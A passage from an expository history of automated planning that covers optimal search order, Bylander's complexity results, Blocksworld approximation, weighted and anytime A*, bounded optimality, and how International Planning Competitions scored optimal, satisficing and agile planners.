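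In *Optimal Detection Search*, a companion report from the same year, Kadane and Simon showed that the theory also covers a single object hidden in one of several boxes. Finding one box empty makes the others more likely to hold the object, but ranking the boxes by their original chances divided by their costs still gives the best order. They list Bellman among those who had already studied both kinds of problem, and they use recurrence equations to calculate the cost of a long search from the costs of its parts.

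The main result of 1975 concerned searches in which some steps must come before others. A digger cannot reach the second layer at a site without removing the first. Suppose a third site, C, has a top layer with a chance of 0.1 and a cost of 10, and a second layer with a chance of 0.8 and a cost of 1. The ratio for the top layer is only 0.01, so a digger who compared only the layers within reach would leave C until last. But the two layers together have a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and an expected cost of 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, which gives a ratio of about 0.075. The digger should therefore search C after B and before A. The expected cost in that order is 12.16, compared with 14.36 if C comes last. Simon and Kadane proved in general that the best search consists of such blocks, taken in order of their ratios, highest first.

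Finding the blocks can be hard. Geiger and Barnett give an algorithm for sites that branch like trees, where each layer has only one layer directly above it. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Their model also allows a dig to reveal that nothing lies further down. If a layer can have several others directly above it, however, Orponen and Greiner (1990) report that finding the cheapest order is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A digger who would be happy with any chest may therefore face a very difficult optimisation problem in deciding where to dig.

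Accepting any solution is narrower than Simon's idea of an aspiration level. The house seller could set a high or low acceptance price and revise it as offers came in. In the treasure problem every chest counts equally, so the digger's standard is fixed. The digger would have an aspiration level only if the chests differed in value and the digger set a minimum value that could rise after easy finds and fall after a series of empty holes. Planning researchers later adopted the word "satisficing" for planners that accept any valid plan, which is a fixed standard like the digger's.

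## 1970 to 2008: how much harder it is to find the best plan

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. They usually work with yes-or-no questions. For planning there are two:

- Does the problem have a valid plan?
- Does it have a valid plan of at most k actions?

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, named these questions PLANSAT and PLANMIN. Answering PLANMIN for different values of k gives the length of a shortest plan. Bylander proved that both questions are PSPACE-complete in general, so they are at the same level of difficulty even though PLANMIN looks harder.

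PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, however long the computation takes. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete. Bylander followed the usual assumption that these are harder than NP-complete problems, for which a proposed answer is quick to check, and that NP-complete problems are harder than those a computer can solve in polynomial time.

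A program can determine whether a plan exists using limited memory, even though the plan itself may be far too long to write down. A problem with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so if any valid plan exists, there is one with fewer than 2ⁿ actions. To test whether at most N actions can lead from state s to state t, the program tries every possible halfway state u, checking whether at most N/2 actions can lead from s to u and at most N/2 from u to t. It checks each half in the same way. After about n halvings only single actions remain, so the program never has to store more than about n halfway states at a time, though it may still take an extremely long time.

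Bylander also showed that a planning problem can simulate any computation that uses limited memory. The facts record the symbol in each memory cell and what the machine will do next. Each step of the machine becomes a few actions, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A planner that was fast on every problem could therefore quickly answer any question in PSPACE. This is true even if every action has only two conditions and two effects.

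These arguments also work with the limit k. The halving method tests for a plan of at most k actions if it starts with N = k. If k is 2ⁿ, a plan of at most k actions exists exactly when any plan exists, so PLANMIN contains PLANSAT as a special case.

These results describe the hardest problems that the planning language can express. A difference between the two questions appears when the actions are simpler, as they often are within a particular domain. Bylander worked out what happens under various restrictions, including these:

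| Restriction | Is there any plan? | Is there a plan of at most k actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions never delete facts | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Each action changes one fact and never requires a fact to be false | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Actions have no conditions | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Each action has at most one condition, and the goal has a fixed number of facts | polynomial | polynomial |

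As an example of the fourth row, suppose a shopper needs thirty items that shops sell only in fixed bundles of three. Buying every bundle on sale gets all thirty items if any plan does. To find out whether ten bundles are enough, the shopper has to look for ten that do not overlap, and no known method does this quickly for every list of bundles. Each purchase is simple, but its value depends on what else the shopper buys.

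Bylander called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", that is, planning by programs that accept any problem in the standard notation. He speculated that researchers would analyse many special kinds of planning problem instead. Researchers are still working on some of the cases he left open. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) returned to problems in which each action has one condition and one effect in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS*.

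### Blocksworld: easy to solve, hard to solve in the fewest moves

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, studied a version of Blocksworld with a single action, which moves a clear block onto another clear block or onto the table. The table has room for all the blocks, and a plan is optimal if no other valid plan has fewer moves. A planner can easily find a valid plan by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so the time to write out the plan grows in proportion to the number of blocks.

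A slightly better method, unstack-stack, leaves the correct parts of the towers alone. Suppose the goal specifies where every block belongs. A block is *in position* if it and everything beneath it are arranged as the goal requires. All other blocks are *misplaced*, including a block that is on the correct block in a tower with a mistake lower down. Let M be the number of misplaced blocks. Unstack-stack moves only the misplaced blocks to the table before it builds the towers. Its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest plan.

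1. Any block on top of a misplaced block is also misplaced. The planner can therefore take misplaced blocks off the tops of the towers without disturbing a block that is in position. This takes at most M moves.
2. Building the towers takes at most one more move for each misplaced block. The whole plan has at most 2M moves.
3. Every valid plan must move each misplaced block at least once. If a block never moves, the block under it is never clear and cannot move either, and the same is true of every block down to the table. That part of the tower would end as it began, with the mistake still in it. The shortest plan therefore has at least M moves.
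4. The unstack-stack plan has at most 2M moves and the shortest has at least M, so the ratio between them is at most 2.

This proof gives a guarantee about the optimum without requiring anyone to find it. Unstack-stack can also come close to the factor of 2. To turn a tower of ten blocks upside down, it puts the top nine blocks on the table and then stacks nine blocks on the former top block, which takes 18 moves. A shorter plan puts the top block on the table, the next one on it, and so on, which takes ten. For a hundred blocks, the numbers are 198 and 100.

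Gupta and Nau's own method avoids this waste by moving a block straight to its final place whenever it can. The difficulty comes when no such move is available. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block is where the other must go, which Gupta and Nau call a *deadlock*. One of them has to go to the table first, so the shortest plan has three moves, although only two blocks are misplaced.

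In general, the length of a shortest plan is the number of misplaced blocks plus the smallest number of blocks that a planner must put on the table temporarily. The planner must move at least one block from every deadlock to the table, and one block can belong to several deadlocks. Choosing the block that resolves the most deadlocks does not always give a shortest plan. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, twelve blocks are misplaced and there are six deadlocks. Moving block J to the table resolves three of them, while moving A, D or G resolves only two. But A, D and G each have to go to the table anyway, and together they resolve all six. The shortest plans have 15 moves, and any plan that moves J to the table has at least 16.

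A single block can be deadlocked by itself if it is misplaced and is above the same other block both at the start and in the goal. Every plan must move it at least twice, once off the tower so that the blocks underneath can be rearranged, and once to put it back.

Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard by starting from a problem already known to be NP-hard: removing as few arrows as possible from a network of one-way arrows so that no closed loops remain. They translated each network into a Blocksworld problem in which every loop becomes a deadlock. For a network with p points, the translation has 2p² + 3p blocks, of which 2p² + 2p are misplaced. There is a plan of at most 2p² + 2p + k moves exactly when removing k arrows is enough to eliminate every loop. A fast method for finding shortest Blocksworld plans would therefore also solve the network problem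 quickly.

Before this result, Gupta and Nau had asked several prominent planning researchers in conversation how hard the problem was, and some thought it was obviously easy while others thought it was obviously hard. It was also unexpected that the difficulty came from deadlock, because researchers had long used Blocksworld to study plans in which achieving one part of the goal undoes another. The best-known example, Sussman's anomaly, starts with C on A and with B on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that puts A on B first has to take it off again, and one that puts B on C first has to undo that to reach A. But the problem contains no deadlock, and Gupta and Nau's simple method solves it in the fewest possible moves by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

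The gap also depends on the rules. With blocks of different sizes, limited table space and a rule that no block may rest on a smaller one, Blocksworld includes the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The shortest solution for p discs has 2ᵖ − 1 moves, or more than a million for twenty discs, so even a planner that accepts any solution must produce at least that many moves.

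### How close simple methods come on average

The factor of 2 is a limit on the worst case. In *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux used randomly generated problems to establish how good the plans of near-optimal methods are on average. They had already found in 1996, according to *Planning by Rewriting* (2011), that unstack-stack plans were about 1.22 times as long as the shortest plans for problems with up to about a hundred blocks.

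Blocks that have to move twice in any plan explain much of this. In *Blocks World Revisited*, Slaney and Thiébaux found that most blocks in a random problem are misplaced and that about 40 percent are deadlocked by themselves. With a hundred blocks, the shortest plan therefore has around 140 moves. Unstack-stack never needs more than 200, so its plan is at most about 1.43 times as long as the shortest, and any other deadlocks would lower that limit. The inverted tower is unusual because it has no deadlocks.

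Slaney and Thiébaux also found that problems with a hundred blocks were hardest to solve optimally when they had about 14 towers. If there are many small towers, few blocks get in each other's way, and if there are only a few tall ones, the deadlocks are small and easy to identify. Most random problems fall in or near the difficult region between these extremes.

A program that must guarantee the shortest plan can handle only much smaller problems. Slaney and Thiébaux say on their project's web page, *Blocks World*, that their optimal planner works well with up to about 150 blocks. Their near-optimal methods could plan for ten thousand blocks in under a second. All these programs were written specifically for Blocksworld, so the comparison does not depend on how well a general planner handles that domain.

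### Other domains and nearly perfect heuristics

In his 2001 thesis on the complexity of planning, Malte Helmert concluded from this kind of analysis that users have no reason to accept long plans in a domain where the best plans are no harder to find than any others. In 2003 he classified the standard test domains of the planning competitions. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) summarises the result that in many of these domains, as in Blocksworld, finding a valid plan is easy but finding an optimal one is hard.

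In 2006 Helmert, Robert Mattmüller and Gabriele Röger asked how closely a fast algorithm could approach the optimum. A domain is in the class APX if some polynomial-time algorithm always finds plans that cost at most a fixed multiple of the optimum. Blocksworld is in APX, with a factor of 2, as are several domains about moving goods or passengers. A stronger guarantee would provide a polynomial-time algorithm for any multiple above 1 that the user chose, such as 1.01. Helmert and Röger report a related limit from the 2006 study that applies to domains where optimal planning is NP-hard. In these domains, no polynomial-time heuristic can always come within a fixed number of actions of the true remaining cost unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time.

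Helmert and Röger then supposed that a planner had such a heuristic anyway. They studied A\* with the heuristic h\* − 1, where h\* is the true remaining cost. This estimate is one action too low everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero. They found that A\* could still need an exponential amount of work.

Their clearest example is Gripper, a domain in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. A person can see immediately that the best plan is to carry two balls at a time. For 16 balls, this takes eight trips there and seven trips back. Picking up two balls, crossing and putting them down takes five actions, and returning takes one, so the plan has 8 × 5 + 7 = 47 actions. The problem has 10,092,544 reachable states, and A\* with the heuristic h\* − 1 must expand at least 5,046,269 of them.

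This happens because the robot can take the balls in any order and in any pairs, so almost every state with an even number of balls in each room lies on some optimal plan. With 16 balls, a plan through such a state takes 47 actions, but the heuristic lowers the estimate f to 46. A\* has to expand every state that it reaches with f below the optimal plan length, and half of all states are of this kind. If the heuristic is too low by three actions, A\* expands nearly all states.

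With the same heuristic, a search that always expanded the state with the lowest h would get one action closer to the goal each time and find a plan of 47 actions after about 47 expansions. The heuristic's estimate at the start is 46, so no plan can have fewer than 46 actions. The other five million expansions serve only to rule out a plan of exactly 46. Helmert and Röger concluded that the main difficulty of optimal planning "lies in proving that no shorter plan exists".

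Real planners showed the same difference. Two of the best optimal planners of the time could solve at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems within reasonable limits of time and memory. FF, which accepted any valid plan, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

Helmert and Röger proved similar results for a lift that collects passengers and for Blocksworld. In one Blocksworld example, the task is to move the top block of a tower to the bottom. With 15 blocks and a heuristic that is too low by one, A\* must expand more than 103 million states. The researchers chose these families of problems because they could analyse them, and typical problems may be easier. On competition problems, the exponential growth was clear for Gripper and the lift, but less so for Blocksworld. One Blocksworld problem with an optimal plan of 30 actions required only 411 expansions when the heuristic was too low by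 one, and 21,135 when it was too low by five.

An older result had suggested that nearly perfect heuristics would be enough. Ira Pohl proved in 1977 that A\* needs only a linear number of expansions if the heuristic's error never exceeds a constant. The proof assumed a single goal state and only one path to each state. Gripper violates the second assumption because the robot can reach the same arrangement of balls in a huge number of ways.

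Actual heuristics are also much less accurate than h\* − 1. In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (2008), Helmert and Mattmüller found that some common heuristics usually give a fixed proportion of the true cost, while others can underestimate it by arbitrarily large factors.

These limits apply to algorithms that only expand states, guided by a heuristic. A planner that treated the balls in Gripper as interchangeable could track only how many are in each room. Helmert and Röger noted that this makes arbitrarily large Gripper problems easy to solve optimally. They recommended more research on such methods because they thought making heuristics still more accurate would achieve little.

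### Weighted A\*: a limit on the extra cost

A planner can also stop asking for a proof that its plan is the best. In 1970 Pohl proposed a version of A\* that multiplies the heuristic by a fixed number w, which is at least 1:

f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n).

g(n) is still the cost so far and h(n) the estimated remaining cost. A higher w makes the search favour states that seem close to the goal, even if the path to them has a high cost. *Faster Than Weighted A\** (2008) calls the algorithm "beautifully simple" and notes that searching more greedily often finds a solution sooner.

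Suppose a driver can reach End through X or through Y. The road to X is 4 long and the road from X to End is also 4, so this route is 8 long. The road to Y is 3 long and the road from Y to End is 4, so this route is 7 long. The straight-line distance to End is 2 from X and 4 from Y. Ordinary A\* gives X a score of 4 + 2 = 6 and Y a score of 3 + 4 = 7. It expands X first and finds the route of length 8. It then expands Y, because Y's score of 7 is lower than 8, and finds the route of length 7. With w = 2, the scores are 4 + 4 = 8 for X and 3 + 8 = 11 for Y. The search expands X, finds the route of length 8 and stops without expanding Y.

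The route is longer than necessary but well within the guaranteed maximum length of 14. The guarantee holds whenever h never overestimates the true remaining cost. The proof resembles the one for ordinary A\*. Let C\* be the optimal cost, and let C be the cost of the plan that weighted A\* returns.

1. Just before the algorithm selects the goal, either it has already found an optimal path to a goal, or some state n on an optimal path is open and has its correct lowest cost g(n). This requires the algorithm to put a state back on the open list whenever it finds a cheaper path to it. In the first case, the goal at the end of that path is itself an open state with its correct cost, so n can stand for it.
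2. The estimate h(n) is no more than the true remaining cost h\*(n), so f(n) ≤ g(n) + w · h\*(n).
3. Since w is at least 1, replacing g(n) with w · g(n) cannot make the right-hand side smaller. Therefore f(n) ≤ w · (g(n) + h\*(n)) = wC\*, because n is on an optimal path.
4. At the goal that the algorithm selects, h is zero and f equals C. The algorithm always selects the open state with the lowest f, so C ≤ f(n) ≤ wC\*.

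With w = 1, this is the guarantee of ordinary A\*. *Heuristic Search Planner 2.0* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes a planner that let the user choose the weight, and gives w = 2 as a setting that finds plans faster.

In the Gripper problem with 16 balls, accepting the weaker guarantee greatly reduces the search. With the heuristic h\* − 1 and w = 2, a state on an optimal plan has a score of g + 2(46 − g) = 92 − g until just before the goal. This score falls as the robot makes progress, so the search follows one plan instead of returning to all the others that looked equally good at the start. It finds a plan of 47 actions after roughly fifty expansions, whereas ordinary A\* needs more than five million. The plan is optimal, but w = 2 guarantees only that it is at most twice as long as an optimal plan.

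### Anytime algorithms: a first plan and then better ones

Users often do not know how much time they will have or which weight to choose. An *anytime algorithm* finds some valid plan quickly and then keeps looking for better ones. If the user interrupts it, it returns the best plan so far. One way to build such a planner is to run weighted A\* repeatedly with a smaller weight each time, as the LAMA planner later did.

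For example, a planner might use the weights 5, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the first search finds a plan of cost 40 and the second finds nothing better. The search with w = 2 finds a plan of cost 30, so the optimum must be at least 15. If the search with w = 1 finishes, its plan is optimal. Meanwhile the planner can discard any state for which g + h is 30 or more, because no plan through such a state can beat the one it already has.

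The unfinished search can also improve the guarantee. Suppose the lowest value of g + h on the open list is 25 while the last search is still running. Any plan not yet found must go through one of the open states, so it costs at least 25. The plan of cost 30 is therefore at most 20 percent more expensive than the optimum, which is a tighter bound than the earlier factor of 2.

A planner can also improve a complete plan directly. *Planning by Rewriting* describes a program that starts with the unstack-stack plan and repeatedly replaces parts of it with better ones. On random Blocksworld problems small enough for the researchers to know the optimal plan length, the program came close to that length without reaching it. For larger problems, they had to estimate the optimal length by dividing the length of the starting plan by 1.22. Such programs are hard to judge partly because approximate methods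 are most useful on the problems whose optimum is hardest to find.

### Counting the time spent planning

An anytime algorithm does not specify when to stop searching. Suppose a driver can find a 12-minute route almost instantly, but finding the best route, which takes 10 minutes to drive, requires 5 minutes of computation. A driver who waits for the best route arrives after 15 minutes, so it is faster to take the 12-minute route.

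Whether the search is worthwhile depends on the computer's speed and how often the driver makes the trip. If a faster computer finds the best route in one minute, the total is 11 minutes, compared with 12 by the quick route. On the slow computer, the search is worthwhile if the driver will make the same trip at least three times, because three trips take 36 minutes by the quick route and 5 + 3 × 10 = 35 minutes by the best one.

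Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this idea precise in the 1990s under the name *bounded optimality*. They looked for the best program instead of the best plan. A program is bounded-optimal for a given computer and range of situations if no other program that can run on that computer achieves better results on average in those situations. The time a program spends computing affects its results because the world keeps changing while it runs.

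Suppose that nine out of ten trips are like the one above. The tenth is a long trip that takes 60 minutes by the first route found and 45 by the best route, and the search again takes 5 minutes. Three programs would produce these average times from request to arrival:

| Program | Short trip | Long trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first route | 12 | 60 | 16.8 |
| Always search for the best route | 15 | 50 | 18.5 |
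| Search only before long trips | 12 | 50 | 15.8 |

If these were the only programs that could run on the computer, the third would be bounded-optimal. For most trips, it returns a route that is not the best, but the program that always returns the best route has the worst average. To compare the programs, a designer has to know how often long trips occur and how much a search is likely to save. The designer can make this comparison in advance, so the program does not have to spend time deciding how long to search.

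Hansson and Mayer had made a similar argument in 1988. They called a solution p-optimal if it has the shortest path, and s-optimal if it is best by all the standards that matter to the user, which can include the time and memory used by the search. A satisficing solution, by which they meant a somewhat longer path found with less work, can therefore be s-optimal. For a robot that has to deliver all of an office building's post in an eight-hour day, a method that takes more than eight hours to compute the best route is useless.

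Hansson and Mayer also described a program that put this into practice for the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame. The search algorithm looked a fixed number of moves ahead, made one move and then looked ahead again. The program predicted how different amounts of lookahead would affect the length of the solution and the time and memory used. It then chose the amount with the best expected result for an imaginary user, who was about equally satisfied with a solution of 20 moves found in eight minutes, 68 moves in six minutes or 93 moves in four. In tests on 1,000 puzzles at each level of difficulty, the program chose the best amount of lookahead 88.3 percent of the time and was within one lookahead level of it 95.4 percent of the time. The Eight Puzzle is small enough to make such predictions fairly easy, and the program had only one setting to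 choose.

Satisficing is different from optimising with search time included. A driver who always takes the first route makes the best choice when searching for a better one takes five minutes, but the wrong choice when it takes one. A driver who minimises total time would switch to searching once a faster computer cut the search to one minute. Both drivers may take the same route on a given day, so the way to tell them apart is to change the search time and see whether they respond.

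Simon's house seller illustrates the same difference. If the seller calculates the lowest acceptable price from the probabilities of future offers, taking the first offer that meets it is an optimal policy. A seller who instead finds the price by trial and adjustment may end up with the same number, but has no guarantee that it is right.

After seeing almost any behaviour, an observer can invent a standard by which it is optimal. For example, a satisficing planner that stops at the first valid plan is optimal if all valid plans count as equally good and any further search counts as a loss. Standards invented this way can't be used to predict behaviour. Hansson and Mayer's claim is more informative because the user states the value of time and solution length before the search begins, so a program can do well or badly by that standard.

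Their approach therefore requires the user to say how many extra moves a minute of computing is worth. Simon's job seeker had no such rate for trading salary against climate, and set a minimum for each. Without a rate, there may be no single best combination of plan and search time, but a planner can still check whether a plan stays within a limit on the number of moves and whether the search finished by a deadline.

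## 1998 to 2023: planning competitions score the two aims separately

Drew McDermott ran the first International Planning Competition in Pittsburgh in 1998. Five planners attempted problems that their developers had not seen. Other researchers have since run the competition every two to five years, and each time they have had to decide what counts as a good result.

McDermott's committee first tried to give each planner a single score that combined the time it took, the length of its plans and how it compared with its rivals. Long and Fox (2011) report in *The 3rd International Planning Competition* that this sometimes gave counter-intuitive results. The committee abandoned the single score and reported plan length and time separately.

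Three of the five planners built on Graphplan, a planner that arranges actions in time steps and allows several in the same step. Graphplan guarantees a plan with the fewest time steps, but that plan may not have the fewest actions. Suppose two vans are available to take two parcels from a depot to a shop. Sending both parcels in one van takes five actions: two to load, one to drive and two to unload. Using both vans takes six. Both plans take three time steps, so Graphplan may return either. The competition measured plan length in actions, so these planners got no credit for guaranteeing the fewest time steps. They competed directly against HSP, which used a heuristic to search for plans and guaranteed nothing about their length.

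In the 2000 competition, planners like HSP were the best in most domains, and those based purely on Graphplan no longer looked competitive. Long and Fox ran the 2002 competition, where some teams entered several versions of the same planner. The team behind the planner FF submitted almost all its results from a version tuned for speed and a few from one tuned for plan quality. The planner LPG had a version that returned the first plan it found, one that kept looking for a better plan, and one that compromised between the two. Long and Fox analysed FF's fast version and LPG's high-quality version, and warned readers to remember this when comparing speeds.

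### Separate tracks in 2004

Jörg Hoffmann and Stefan Edelkamp, who organised the main part of the 2004 competition, put optimal and satisficing planners into separate tracks. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (Hoffmann and Edelkamp, 2011) defines optimal planners as those that "prove a guarantee on the quality of the found solution". Satisficing planners guarantee only that the plan is correct.

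The organizers thought the earlier practice of comparing optimal planners with other planners was unfair, because optimal planners "are essentially solving a different problem". They cited Helmert's results showing that finding a valid plan is easier than finding an optimal one in most of the benchmark domains. They also saw a "huge performance gap" between the two kinds of planner in practice. Seven systems entered the optimal track, including planners of a type that had been absent in 2002.

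During the competition, the organisers called the second group "sub-optimal" planners. They changed the name to "satisficing" afterwards because a planner can find an optimal plan without guaranteeing that it will. The category's name is Simon's word, but its meaning is different. Simon's house seller stops at the first offer that meets a standard, whereas the competition's definition includes no standard of quality and no rule about when to stop. It covers a planner that returns the first valid plan it finds as well as one that spends half an hour looking for improvements.

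Weighted A\* with a weight of 2 fits neither definition well. It proves that its plan costs at most twice the optimum. Taken literally, the first definition would count it as an optimal planner, although its plans need not be optimal.

### The scoring rules of 2008

In 2008 the organisers gave every action a cost and asked for plans with the lowest total cost. Each planner had thirty minutes per problem, and finishing early did not raise its score.

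In the optimal tracks, the score was the number of problems solved. A planner that returned even one non-optimal plan in a domain scored zero for the whole domain under the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema*, although the organisers would try to give the planner's authors a chance to fix the bug. The organisers checked optimality by comparing plans with reference solutions, many of which they hoped to get from programs written specially for each domain. They did not ask for a proof of optimality.

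The penalty discouraged guessing. Suppose a planner without any guarantee finds a plan for all thirty problems in a domain, and each plan has an independent 95 percent chance of being optimal. The chance that all thirty are optimal is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, so if the organisers catch every mistake, the planner's expected score is about 6.4. A planner that solves only ten problems but guarantees optimal plans scores 10.

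In the satisficing tracks, a planner received the quality ratio (the optimal or best known cost divided by its plan's cost) for each problem it solved. According to the *Evaluation schema* for these tracks, the planner with the highest sum won. Plan quality therefore still counted, and a planner that stopped at its first plan gave up any points it could have earned by improving that plan in the time left.

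A sum of ratios mixes plan quality with coverage, the number of problems solved. Suppose a domain has ten problems, each with an optimal cost of 20. Planner A solves all ten with plans that cost 40. Planner B solves only five, with plans that cost 20.

| Measure | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10 | 5 |
| Satisficing score | 10 × 20/40 = 5 | 5 × 20/20 = 5 |
| Optimal-track score | 0 | 5 |

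The two planners receive the same satisficing score. Reducing a plan from twice the optimal cost to the optimal cost earns half a point, as does finding a plan at twice the optimal cost for a previously unsolved problem. But a delivery company that must serve all ten customers would choose A, while a company that could plan the other five routes by hand might prefer B.

A score can fall later because the ratio depends on the best known plan. After the event, the International Planning Competition published updated results with better reference plans, which lowered the planners' scores.

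### LAMA: a quick plan followed by cheaper ones

LAMA, by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, won the main satisficing track in 2008. In *The LAMA Planner* (2014), they explain that they designed it for the competition's rules. LAMA first looks for any plan as fast as it can, then spends the remaining time looking for lower-cost ones.

The first search is greedy, always expanding the state that seems closest to the goal, regardless of the actions taken to reach it. LAMA estimates this distance with two heuristics. One, taken from FF, ignores the facts that actions delete, finds a plan for this easier problem and uses it to estimate the distance to the goal. The other counts the *landmarks* still to be reached, which are conditions that every valid plan must make true at some point. Suppose a box has to travel by truck and plane to another city, and its own city has one airport. Every valid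 plan must bring the box to that airport and later put it in a plane, so a state in which the box has reached the airport has fewer landmarks left than one in which it is still at the warehouse. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is in general as hard as planning itself, so LAMA looks only for landmarks that are easy to identify.

Once it has a plan, LAMA runs weighted A\* repeatedly with decreasing weights. Each time it finds a better plan, it discards its list of open states and starts again from the initial state. Restarting repeats some work but helps correct early mistakes. After a search finds a plan, many of the open states are close to the goal, where the heuristic is low, so continuing the search would mostly try to improve the end of the plan, even if the first step was wrong.

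Richter and Westphal illustrate this with a small grid with two possible goals. The heuristic underestimates distances on the left side, so the first search goes left and finds a path of cost 6. If the search continues with a lower weight, it explores many more squares on the left before finding another path of cost 6. If it starts again instead, it soon tries the square to the right of the start and finds the optimal path, which costs 5.

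LAMA solved 252 of the 270 competition problems. Its first plans earned 182 points. Later searches raised the total to 227, and the average quality ratio of its plans from about 0.72 to 0.90.

### Paying attention to cost could reduce coverage

The 2008 organisers also ran a simple planner of their own for comparison. A poster from the International Planning Competition (2008) describes this baseline in two steps: it threw away all the action costs and ran FF, which by then was about eight years old. It stopped at the first plan, which FF had looked for without knowing what any action cost. The results poster of the International Planning Competition (2008) gives the scores of the top six, rounded here to whole numbers:

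| Planner | Score out of 270 |
|---|---|
| LAMA | 236 |
| Baseline that ignored costs | 176 |
| FF(hsa) | 169 |
| FF(ha) | 157 |
| C3 | 151 |
| SGPlan 6 | 140 |

The baseline ignored costs but still came second on a score that depended on them. It was not a competitor, so the runner-up prize went to FF(hsa), a planner that did take costs into account.

The baseline might have done even better. It scored only 4 out of 30 in a computer security domain, where Richter and Westphal say it had trouble reading the very large problem files. Without that domain, the baseline's lead over FF(hsa) grows from 7 points to 25, and LAMA's lead over the baseline shrinks from 60 to 34.

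Richter and Westphal tested six versions of LAMA to find out why cost-sensitive planners did so badly. The heuristics estimated the number of actions left, the cost of those actions, or the sum of the two, and each of these three options was tested with and without landmarks. All six versions kept looking for cheaper plans after finding the first.

| What the heuristics estimated | Solved without landmarks | Score | Solved with landmarks | Score |
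|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 254 | 220 | 254 | 229 |
| Cost | 224 | 194 | 249 | 217 |
| Number of actions plus cost | 223 | 201 | 252 | 227 |

Without landmarks, the planner solved thirty fewer problems when it considered only cost. Adding landmarks recovered most of this loss. The bottom right entry is the version of LAMA that competed, which would have scored slightly higher if its heuristics had ignored costs.

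On the problems that both versions solved without landmarks, the cost-sensitive version's first plans cost about 12 percent less on average than those of the version that counted actions. After the later searches, the difference was only about 1 percent. Finding a short plan first and reducing its cost afterwards usually worked as well as looking for a low-cost plan from the start, and it solved more problems, but the experiment does not show that planners should ignore cost altogether.

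One reason is that a lower-cost plan can require more actions than a higher-cost one. In the Elevators domain, travelling n floors costs 6 + n in a slow lift and 2 + 3n in a fast lift. Taking a passenger up eight floors in a fast lift costs 26. Two four-floor rides in slow lifts cost only 20 in total, but the passenger has to change lifts halfway, so the plan needs six actions instead of three.

The cost-sensitive version without landmarks solved 15 of the 30 Elevators problems, while the version that counted actions solved all 30. On the 15 that both solved, the cost-sensitive version's final plans had costs about 51 percent higher. Its heuristic found the lowest-cost journey for each passenger separately, which favoured the slow lifts and missed the savings from carrying several people together in a fast one. Richter and Westphal say this only partly explains the results. In the computer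 security domain, by contrast, final plans had costs about 19 percent lower when the heuristic used costs.

Zero-cost actions cause another problem, because a search guided only by cost can keep adding them to a plan forever without raising its total cost. LAMA therefore adds the number of actions to the cost. It scores five zero-cost actions at 5 and two actions of cost 1 at 4, so it ranks the second option higher even though the first has a lower cost. The effect depends on the scale of the costs, and the number of actions hardly matters if each one costs thousands.

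The baseline in the 2008 optimal track was even simpler. It was A\* with a heuristic of zero, which gives the search no guidance, yet it solved 116 of 240 problems, one more than Gamer, the winner.

### Speed, cost limits and the results of 2023

Speed did not count towards the 2008 scores. The International Planning Competition (2014) added an *agile* track, where the aim was to minimise computing time. Any valid plan counts, regardless of its quality, so this track comes closest to satisficing planning in the sense of accepting any plan that works.

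The 2018 competition also had a cost-bounded track. Each problem came with a maximum cost, and a planner scored a point only if its plan stayed within it. In the terms used earlier, the planner needed a satisfactory plan. The limit resembles Simon's aspiration level more closely than the satisficing track's scoring does, because a planner gained nothing by improving a plan that already met it. But the organisers set the standard, and the planner could not lower it when a problem turned out to be hard.

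The 2023 competition kept the optimal, satisficing and agile tracks. It used seven new domains, including Rubik's Cube, a board game and the layout of circuits for quantum computers. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023*, give the agile score for a problem solved in t seconds as

1 − log(t)/log(300),

with a full point for any plan found within the first second. A plan found after 10 seconds scores about 0.60, one found after 100 seconds scores 0.19, and one found after 300 seconds scores nothing. Between 1 and 300 seconds, halving the time always adds about 0.12 points, whether it saves one second or a hundred.

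Baselines again did well in all three tracks:

| Track | What the score measured | Winning score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | problems solved optimally | Ragnarok, 77 | search with no heuristic, 50 |
| Satisficing | sum of quality ratios | Scorpion Maidu, 71.86 | LAMA, 68.76 |
| Agile | speed | DecStar-2023, 40.25 | LAMA, stopping at its first plan, 40.28 |

Levitron shared the satisficing prize, with 71.79 points. LAMA would have come fourth in that track, fifteen years after it won. In the agile track, LAMA scored slightly higher than every entrant. In the optimal track, the search without a heuristic solved more problems than half of the 22 entrants did, although the best planners were now well ahead of it.

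These totals hide large differences between domains. In Labyrinth, where a robot must escape a maze whose walls can move, both satisficing winners scored zero. A planner that came eighteenth overall had by far the highest score in that domain, 14.14. Fišer and Pommerening asked their audience not to conclude that only the winners were state of the art.

In another domain, a logic puzzle called Slitherlink, every valid plan is optimal because each puzzle has one solution and plans differ only in the order in which they draw its lines. Every plan a satisficing planner found therefore earned a full point, and the quality ratio measured only coverage.

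### When some goals are not worth their cost

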